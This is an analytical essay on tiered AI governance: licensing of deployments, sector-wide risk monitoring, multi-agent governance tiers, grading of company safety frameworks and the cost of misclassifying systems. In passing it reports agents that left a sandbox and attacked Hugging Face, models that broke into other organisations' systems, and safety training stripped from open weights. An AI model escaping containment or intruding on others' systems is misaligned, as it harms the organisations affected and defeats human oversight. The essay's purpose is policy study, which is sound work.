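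An independent body would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating sets the tier. Autonomy ranges from level 0, where a system answers prompts, to level 4, where it acquires resources, creates other agents or changes its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. A system for operational use in critical infrastructure is always in Tier 3.

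Toh and Jain would not let anyone publish the weights of Tier 3 systems, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama model for less than $200. But the ban on publishing weights fits poorly with tiers that depend on use. If a waterworks lets a small, freely available model control its pumps, the system belongs in Tier 3, even though anyone can already download the model.

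*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing each deployment separately, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Each licence would cover a particular model with its data, possible actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use, in one country and one sector. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability, and it would have to reach the threshold on all five.

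For critical infrastructure, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold. Suppose every threshold is 70, and the grid agent scores 85, 80, 78, 90 and, for auditability, 72, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Its average is 81 and every score is above 70, but its auditability could be as low as 67, so it gets no licence. The company could improve the agent's logs and apply again.

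Requiring five passes also means rejecting some deployments that deserve a licence. If such a deployment has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the errors are independent, it fails at least one 23% of the time. Saparning also defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet the rule approves high scores, so assessors would have to reverse the scale for risk and for externality.

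A successful applicant gets a digital certificate that expires on a set date and that the authority can revoke after an incident or a change to the model. Other companies' software could check the certificate automatically before giving the agent access. These certificates may be the most practical part of the scheme, and a regulator could adopt them without the scores.

### Watching for risk across the sector

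Licensing deployments one at a time can miss a danger that many companies share. Banking regulators learned this in 2008, when banks that had each looked sound turned out to have made similar bets. The regulators responded with "macro-prudential" rules, which deal with risks that build up across the whole financial system.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) applies the idea to AI that developers use internally. Companies and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist teams with response plans ready. Each model would also need safeguards in proportion to three measures.

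The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for R in highly capable models. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for that minimum, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated.

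The next measure is testing effort, calculated by multiplying each tester's hours by weights for independence and access. The illustrative access weights are 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary customer access, so a thousand hours by fully independent testers with customer access would count as 200. The last measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

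The regulator would track how fast the total ECAR of the most important developers is rising to detect a build-up across the industry, and would tighten requirements during a surge. But because the scales are relative, the total could understate a surge. If every company made its agents twice as autonomous, each would still have the same A, and the total would not change. Mehta's index also uses dangerous-capability tests and progress on agent benchmarks, which might detect increases that the total does not show.

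Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot and has planned, but not yet run, the exercises that would validate the system. No US agency currently has the authority to require such reports.

### Agents that cross organisations

An agent's risk also depends on whose agents it interacts with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

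- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as they might in an online marketplace, but each controls only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet strangers on the internet, and no authority governs them all.

The electricity company's agent moves from singular to federated governance when it starts trading power with neighbouring companies' agents, even if its own capability and permissions haven't changed. If the agents' combined behaviour makes prices or power flows unstable, the company can no longer fix the problem alone.

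Reid and colleagues use the tiers to identify who can act on each risk rather than to prescribe particular safeguards. Their interviews with companies suggest that most businesses are still in the lowest tier. In mid-2026 few were deliberately connecting agents even across their own departments.

### Singapore and China

Singapore and China have voluntary frameworks that take deployment into account. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026, and Reid and colleagues list it among reputable guides for organisations that use agents. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it.

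In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It analyses each risk by deployment environment, source of threat and enabling capability, and sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. Neither framework imposes new legal duties on a company when it gives its agent a particular permission, such as control of a circuit breaker.

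### One grid agent under four frameworks

The dispatch agent shows how much these approaches differ. Suppose a private company installs the agent in 2028. Its government has designated the company as critical, and the agent uses a leading general-purpose model that is below FLI's limits on computation. The table compares this use with two safer uses of the same model.

| Framework | Drafts letters | Recommends dispatch, engineer approves | Dispatches by itself |
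|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, draft guidelines | Not high-risk | Unclear | Probably high-risk |
| FLI | RT2 | RT2 | RT3 |
| Toh and Jain | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Stix and colleagues | Probably not high-stakes | High-stakes | High-stakes |

The EU result depends on which example a regulator considers closest. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, and an agent that adjusts power stations looks similar. But the provider could call this optimisation and point out that separate equipment disconnects overloaded lines. The draft tells regulators to take such backups into account.

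In FLI's scheme, the approval step affects a system's tier but the grid does not. Toh and Jain's scheme puts all three uses in Tier 3, because the model's capability alone is enough to qualify. Their requirements would also do little for safety here, since an electricity company would easily pass the vetting and its agent would be just as likely to make mistakes afterwards.

Stix and colleagues' framework comes closest to how an ordinary engineer would see the three jobs, but it also leaves the most to the company's own judgement. For a regulator, it might be most useful to combine their test of the setting with Saparning's revocable licence.

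### What each framework measures

None of the frameworks covers all five deployment conditions. "Partly" in the table means a framework covers something related to the condition, such as a model's present capability instead of how fast capability is growing.

| Framework | Autonomy | Capability growth | Access to critical infrastructure | Audit quality | Competition between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
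| EU high-risk category | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| FLI | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Toh and Jain | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Saparning | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mehta | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reid and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row is empty because shared governance isn't one of the five conditions, though it affects how quickly anyone can stop a failure. The EU has a separate tier for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which partly makes up for the gap in its high-risk category.

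Several frameworks require audits, but only Mehta's gives less credit for testing by people with little independence or access. Even Mehta's measures the effort put into an audit, not how likely the audit was to detect a problem. None of the frameworks includes competition between states, which would be hard to add because an inspector can't measure it by examining a system, as they can an agent's permissions. Competition is more likely to affect the tiers indirectly, by leading a government to set the thresholds too low or grant exemptions.

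### When the use changes after approval

A company may get approval for one use and then gradually move to another. The grid agent might begin by reading sensors, then adjust a few settings, and a year later control half the region's grid. Neither the developer's model card nor the original approval would reflect the change.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that turns someone else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An electricity company that connected a general-purpose assistant to its controls could therefore become responsible for documenting a system whose training it knows little about. That should make the company more cautious, provided it realises that the duties apply to it. The draft guidelines also treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system,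 so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting a dangerous job into parts that look harmless.

Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose a rule requires a new approval whenever a change extends an agent's reach by more than 10%. Twenty changes of 5% each would multiply its reach by 2.7 without triggering a review. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one they last approved, rather than with the one before it.

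Software can do some of the enforcement. If a certificate lists the permissions the authority approved, the grid's control system can reject any command they don't allow. Mehta would recalculate a model's score whenever its reach changes. Neither method helps when the permissions stay the same but the circumstances change, for example when the company dismisses the engineers who checked the agent's work.

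### Deployers without the necessary expertise

Tiers based on use put a heavy burden on organisations that know little about AI. Reid and colleagues found that companies with no technical expertise can now buy agents from specialist suppliers. A small waterworks may not be able to tell whether an agent's controls work, let alone model how a failure would spread.

The supplier can't fill the gap alone, because it doesn't know the waterworks. It may not even know that its product is high-risk, since the EU doesn't require critical entities to disclose their status to suppliers. The Commission suggests that operators write the high-risk requirements into their contracts, but this too works only if the operators know what to ask for.

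Public bodies have the same problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants them to classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and how easily they could reverse an error. They would also agree in advance on what triggers stricter controls, and review all of this every three or six months. The framework would need staff who follow AI closely, and ministries that already have such staff probably need it least. Xavier says nobody has tested it.

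Central experts could do the work instead, but it would take a great deal of their time. If a country had 5,000 high-stakes deployments and each review took one expert two weeks, a single round would take more than 200 expert-years. Reviewing 20 leading models at the same rate would take less than one expert-year. This difference is the best practical argument for regulating developers, and it means detailed reviews of deployments have to focus on the few hundred that could do the most harm. For the others, suppliers could offer standard configurations with tested limits, so that a waterworks would only have to choose a safe product, not design one.

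### Uses that nobody declares

Tiers based on declared use offer little protection against misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to design a weapon doesn't declare that purpose. Company capability thresholds are most useful against this kind of risk. Toh and Jain's access controls help somewhat, because a provider that knows its users can notice suspicious behaviour and cut off the users responsible.

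Rules based on use can also miss AI systems that developers use internally. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the market or into service, but covers general-purpose models only when a provider puts them on the market. Mehta notes that developers of the largest models have some duties during development, but that internal tools never meant for sale remain largely outside formal regulation. Even a rule that covered internal use might have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the EU's list of high-risk uses does not include cybersecurity tests in a sandbox.

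This objection is serious for the EU category but weaker against the other proposals. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes setting, FLI's tiers apply before training starts, and Mehta designed his system for internal use. The harder problem is that OpenAI's agents did not stay in their sandbox, so the documented setting was wrong. A developer could allow for this by rating each internal test by what the agents could reach if the sandbox failed.

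## How to judge a tiered framework

A tiered framework reduces risk only if its trigger catches the dangerous systems, companies put the higher tier's safeguards in place, and those safeguards prevent harm. If each of these three steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the framework prevents about half of the harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). If companies never comply, it prevents none, however good the trigger is.

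The ways in which tiers can fail suggest what to check:

- Can somebody measure the trigger before harm occurs? A developer can test a model's hacking ability before release, but it can confirm several months of faster research only once those months are over.
- Do a tier's safeguards reduce the risk the tier is meant for? Vetting an electricity company does little to stop its grid agent from making mistakes.
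- Does reclassification keep pace with change? An operator may widen an agent's permissions or replace its model long after the original approval.
- Does somebody independent verify compliance? A developer with a product waiting for release has a reason to find that it has met its own standard.
- Does the framework hold when a rival ignores it? In a close race, a promise that depends on everyone else's caution may lapse when it matters most.
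- Are the costs in proportion to the risk? Restrictions on harmless systems delay useful work and use up experts' time.
- Does whoever sets the acceptable level of risk have the authority to do so? Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in an AI company's decisions.

A framework can prevent harm and still fail some of these tests. A government that secretly blocked every model it disliked might prevent some disasters, but it would do badly on cost and legitimacy.

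### A rubric for company frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is an early template for judging a tiered framework. Its seven criteria apply to the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

| Group | Criterion | What graders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
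| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have the power to carry them out |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
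| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework |

The rubric has 21 indicators to make these criteria more concrete. To judge credibility, for example, graders look for a plausible causal path from the company's tests and safeguards to a lower risk. Graders score each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes, so even the best framework in the industry can get a poor grade.

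Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade a framework. Outside researchers can fill in a survey, or they can grade the framework, discuss their reasons at a workshop, and then revise their grades. Auditors with access to confidential information and key staff can also do the grading. Only an audit is likely to reveal that a company ignores its own framework.

The rubric has no weights, although Alaga and colleagues accept that the criteria probably aren't equally important. This is a problem when two criteria conflict. A company that promises almost nothing can easily keep its promises, so its framework could get an A for feasibility and an F for credibility. Averaging those grades would make an empty framework look mediocre instead of useless. None of the seven criteria covers the burden a framework places on the public, or whether a company should be deciding what risk is acceptable.

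### What the companies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies using a more detailed scheme, with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Much of the scheme checks whether a company's if-then commitments use measurable thresholds for how dangerous a model has become and how well its safeguards work. The study came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

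Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Best available practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

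The figures in the last column average 54%, which is what equal weights for the four dimensions would produce. With equal weights, a company at the median in every dimension could raise its total from about 18% to 32%, almost level with Anthropic, by adopting the best available governance alone. Its thresholds and safeguards would be as weak as before. An average also hides a missing step, such as a safeguard that doesn't work, which can make the rest of the framework worthless.

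Nearly all the companies shared some gaps. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Many said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

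Stelling and colleagues graded only what the documents commit companies to, so exceeding or breaking those commitments doesn't affect a company's score. They also recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Low scores partly reflect how young the field is, but the 54% figure suggests that companies could do much better by copying one another.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, gives newer grades. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework. According to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so these grades measure more than the companies' own rules.

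The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause near dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they described this as moving the goalposts. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Someone who thinks a pause by one company achieves nothing would deduct fewer marks for weakening or dropping the promise.

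Both assessments put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, because the index's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. They also give very different impressions of the best framework, since 34% sounds like a clear failure and a B− sounds like a respectable pass. Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments, which may explain some of the difference, but the different scales probably explain more.

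Mistral, which came last overall, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify. It is right that some safeguards, such as monitoring users, don't work for such models, but a criterion about risk isn't unfair just because one way of releasing models makes it harder to meet.

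### Models that are dangerous only together

A company can follow its framework perfectly and still miss a danger the framework doesn't measure. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a safety tier as a measurement of something nobody can observe directly, much as an exam grade measures ability. A good measurement has to be valid, meaning it reflects the actual risk, and reliable, meaning different assessors get the same result.

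She identifies six problems in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. The most important for tiers is that several models can each fall below a threshold but exceed it when used together. Suppose a cyberattack has two stages, and a model enters the top tier if it has at least a 10% chance of completing both. One model succeeds at the first stage 60% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, while another has the reverse rates. Each completes the whole attack 3% of the time, so both stay in the lower tier. But an attacker who uses each model for the stage it is good at succeeds 36% of the time.

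Harm can also add up without cooperation between models. If a regulator allows each model an expected harm of $100 million a year, 20 models at $90 million each all comply, but together they cause an expected $1.8 billion. A limit on the total would deal with this, but somebody would have to divide it among competing companies. Harm from combinations of models is harder to deal with, because 20 models can form 190 pairs. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, though she warns against relying on the results alone.

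Incident reporting has a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the rules of places that have no leading AI developer, including the European Union as a whole. It found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and it cites other researchers who found the same gap in California's SB 53.

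Kasirzadeh also raises the problem of indirect harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which would leave out a model that contributed to a war by intensifying an arms race. The EU's draft guidelines exclude some electricity forecasts for a similar reason. Direct causes are easier to prove, so limiting a framework to them makes it more reliable but less valid.

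The thresholds also need better justification. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far higher threshold than California's. Developers have an interest in the higher threshold because it would put fewer of their models in a strict tier. Kasirzadeh wants international groups from several disciplines to set and defend these thresholds, and developers to be accountable when they wrongly place a dangerous model in a low tier.

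Anthropic has since replaced the policy she examined. But most triggers still apply to one model at a time, so the problem of combinations remains.

### Terms that lack agreed tests

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law on the most advanced AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate them before release, outside auditors would check their developers every year, and the law would override state laws on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

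Khan's main objection to the blueprint is that its most important terms have no agreed definition or test. It never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work out the methods later with the companies it evaluates. Khan thinks this would give those companies lasting influence, because they would help decide what counts as dangerous.

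Definitions can take years to settle. In 2022 the United States passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Khan therefore worries that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests existed, companies could go for years without any working rules.

CAISI also could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which would be most likely when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension as one alternative to automatic permission. She also questions the need for a new industry of private auditors when there are only about five leading developers. Government staff could assess those developers directly, without being paid by them.

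Undefined terms are a stronger reason to delay enforcing such tiers than to delay preparing them. Even without an agreed measure of self-improvement, a company can publish its test results and report a break-in, and Khan considers publication the most workable part of the plan. A legal ban or a licence needs more precise definitions, because a developer could otherwise challenge almost any decision in court.

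### How ready governments are

Even a precise law needs officials who can apply it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas. Researchers used public documents to answer factual questions, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents, and graded each country from S (the highest) to D on each indicator. They treat S and A as signs of relatively stable arrangements.

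Countries did best on institutions, where 51% of the grades were S or A. The share was 36% for verification and compliance, 34% for technical safety and evaluation, and 27% for accountability. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. Governments are therefore weakest in several of the areas that matter most to a tiered framework.

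The grades are easy to check but rather coarse. To get an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of a real incident that officials received or handled. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B, the same as a country with only the channel. The researchers also recorded "no" whenever they couldn't find evidence, which penalises governments that publish little. They sensibly did not add up the grades or rank countries, and they warn that a country may adopt a rule without carrying it out.

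The groups that produce these assessments overlap. Zeng Yi, who co-leads the conference's AI safety programme, was also one of the seven reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*. Two of the SaferAI researchers contributed to the conference's report, as did AI companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. This is normal in a small field, but similar conclusions from different scorecards therefore confirm each other less than they appear to.

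### Testing a policy by simulation

Governments might also learn something by simulating a framework before adopting it. AI models can play the companies, agencies and foreign governments that a law would affect, but their behaviour may be plausible without being accurate. To test accuracy, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built *GPS-BENCH*, a benchmark based on 1,233 real laws and policies, with 679 human-labelled cases for scoring. It tests predictions of whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it affects, and whether each gains or loses.

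Models do not yet predict whether a measure will pass much better than a simple guess based on where the measure came from. That guess scored 0.86 in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed. A model that read only the text scored 0.80, and adding information about earlier political events raised this to 0.89.

Finding the affected groups was harder. The score here runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both omissions and false alarms. A model without special training scored 0.39, and one trained on past cases scored 0.62. Models were better at predicting who gains or loses, scoring 0.77 even without special training.

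Simulations of a tiered framework may be most useful for identifying the groups that would bear its costs and probably lobby against it. They seem less useful for predicting how rival states would react. In one experiment, none of 77 coalitions between simulated organisations crossed the US-China divide. When the researchers told the models to cross it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A government could therefore get almost any answer it wanted by changing the instructions.

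Le and colleagues do not score whether a policy reduces risk. A simulation could correctly predict that a licensing law will pass and cost developers money without showing whether the law will prevent a disaster.

### The cost of placing a system in the wrong tier

Any trigger can place a dangerous system in too low a tier, where the safeguards are inadequate, or a safe one in too high a tier, where the restrictions serve no purpose. Better tests reduce both mistakes, but with a given test, moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

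Suppose a regulator has 100 systems to classify, of which 10 are dangerous, and that unnecessary restrictions cost $100 million per system. To keep the example simple, suppose the top tier's safeguards prevent all the harm. The cheapest trigger then depends on how much harm a dangerous system does in the lower tier:

| Trigger for the top tier | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems restricted | Total cost at $200 million per miss | At $2 billion | At $20 billion |
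|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing qualifies | 10 | 0 | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| High threshold | 5 | 5 | $1.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $100.5 billion |
| Low threshold | 1 | 40 | $4.2 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| Everything qualifies | 0 | 90 | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

The high threshold is cheapest if a miss costs $200 million, and the low threshold is cheapest if a miss costs $2 billion. At $20 billion, the regulator would do best to ignore the test and put every system in the top tier. People who agree about the test can therefore still disagree about the threshold if they expect different amounts of harm.

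The same reasoning applies to a single system. If K is the cost of restricting a safe system and L is the cost of missing a dangerous one, the system belongs in the top tier when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds K/(K + L). With K at $100 million and L at $2 billion, the threshold is 4.8%. Weaker safeguards raise the threshold because placing a dangerous system in the top tier then prevents less harm. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, a miss would cost only $1 billion more than a correct classification, and the threshold would rise to 9.1%.

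A developer that chooses its own tier pays the full cost of restrictions, but would probably pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. If it expected to pay for 1% of the damage, a miss would cost it $20 million, and it would choose the top tier only when the system was more than 83% likely to be dangerous. Even an honest developer that considered only its own costs would therefore set the threshold far too high. This is a strong reason to let somebody else set the threshold, or to make developers liable for more of the harm.

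### OpenAI's framework and the EU's compared

The criteria give mixed results for real frameworks. The table applies them to one capability-based example (the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that governed Astra) and one use-based example (the EU's high-risk category for critical infrastructure).

| Criterion | OpenAI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger measurable before harm | Mostly, through tests before release | Partly, because the purpose is known but the examples conflict |
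| Safeguards reduce the risk | Partly | Unknown until the duties begin |
| Keeps pace with change | Fairly well | Poorly, because many older systems are exempt |
| Independent verification | Weak | Possible, once regulators can enforce the duties |
| Holds when a rival defects | Only under certain conditions | Yes, within the EU |
| Proportionate cost | Disputed | Disputed |
| Legitimate authority | Weak | Strong within the EU |

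OpenAI's framework does better on speed. The company went from suspecting a Critical capability to confirming it in less than a month, while the EU has postponed the duties in its law until December 2027. The EU does better on authority, because elected politicians adopted its law and companies can't rewrite it. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing.

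Whether OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals is justified depends on what share of the criminals OpenAI refuses would get the same help from such a rival, which nobody has measured. If 90% would, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent only a tenth of the harm they would otherwise prevent, and relaxing them does little damage. If only 20% would, the safeguards keep most of their value, and the exception looks like an excuse. The share could be closer to 20% for amateurs who try one popular chatbot and give up, and closer to 90% for professional hackers.

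Whether the EU's draft guidelines are right to exclude outage warnings depends largely on how far people can be trusted to catch a system's errors. The exclusion is reasonable if the worry is false alarms, which an engineer can check and dismiss. It is harder to defend if the worry is missed outages, because nobody can review a warning that the system never gave. A regulator who worries mainly about reckless automatic switching could approve of the exclusion, but one who worries about engineers relying on a faulty tool should not.

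Use-based rules elsewhere often have the more basic weakness that officials can't act until somebody misuses a system. Schwab and colleagues found that bans in the 20 jurisdictions they studied target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

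Neither the EU's approach nor OpenAI's framework is a good substitute for the other. The EU's approach would be better for governing an electricity company's grid agent, provided that its duties were in force and covered the agent. OpenAI's framework is more useful for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because the danger exists before any customer has declared a use.

### Whether better scores mean less harm

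Nobody has yet shown that higher-rated frameworks lead to less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI received the two best grades for their frameworks in July 2026, and both have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. These disclosures don't show that good frameworks are useless, because both companies build some of the most capable models and run large numbers of agents, and a company that never searches its records won't find incidents to disclose.

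Incidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose a company averages four serious incidents a year, and it had two in the year after it improved its framework. If incidents occur independently and the improvement had no effect, the company would still have a 24% chance of two or fewer. Catastrophes will be even rarer, and researchers can't wait for enough of them to compare.

Smaller failures could provide better evidence. Researchers could count unauthorised actions per million agent tasks, using the same definition and search method at every company, and see whether the rate falls after a company adopts a particular safeguard. If companies adopted the safeguard at different times, researchers could more easily separate its effect from that of general improvements in AI. Companies would have to share comparable records of incidents and near misses, but three-quarters of the countries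 in the November assessment still lack stable arrangements for collecting them.
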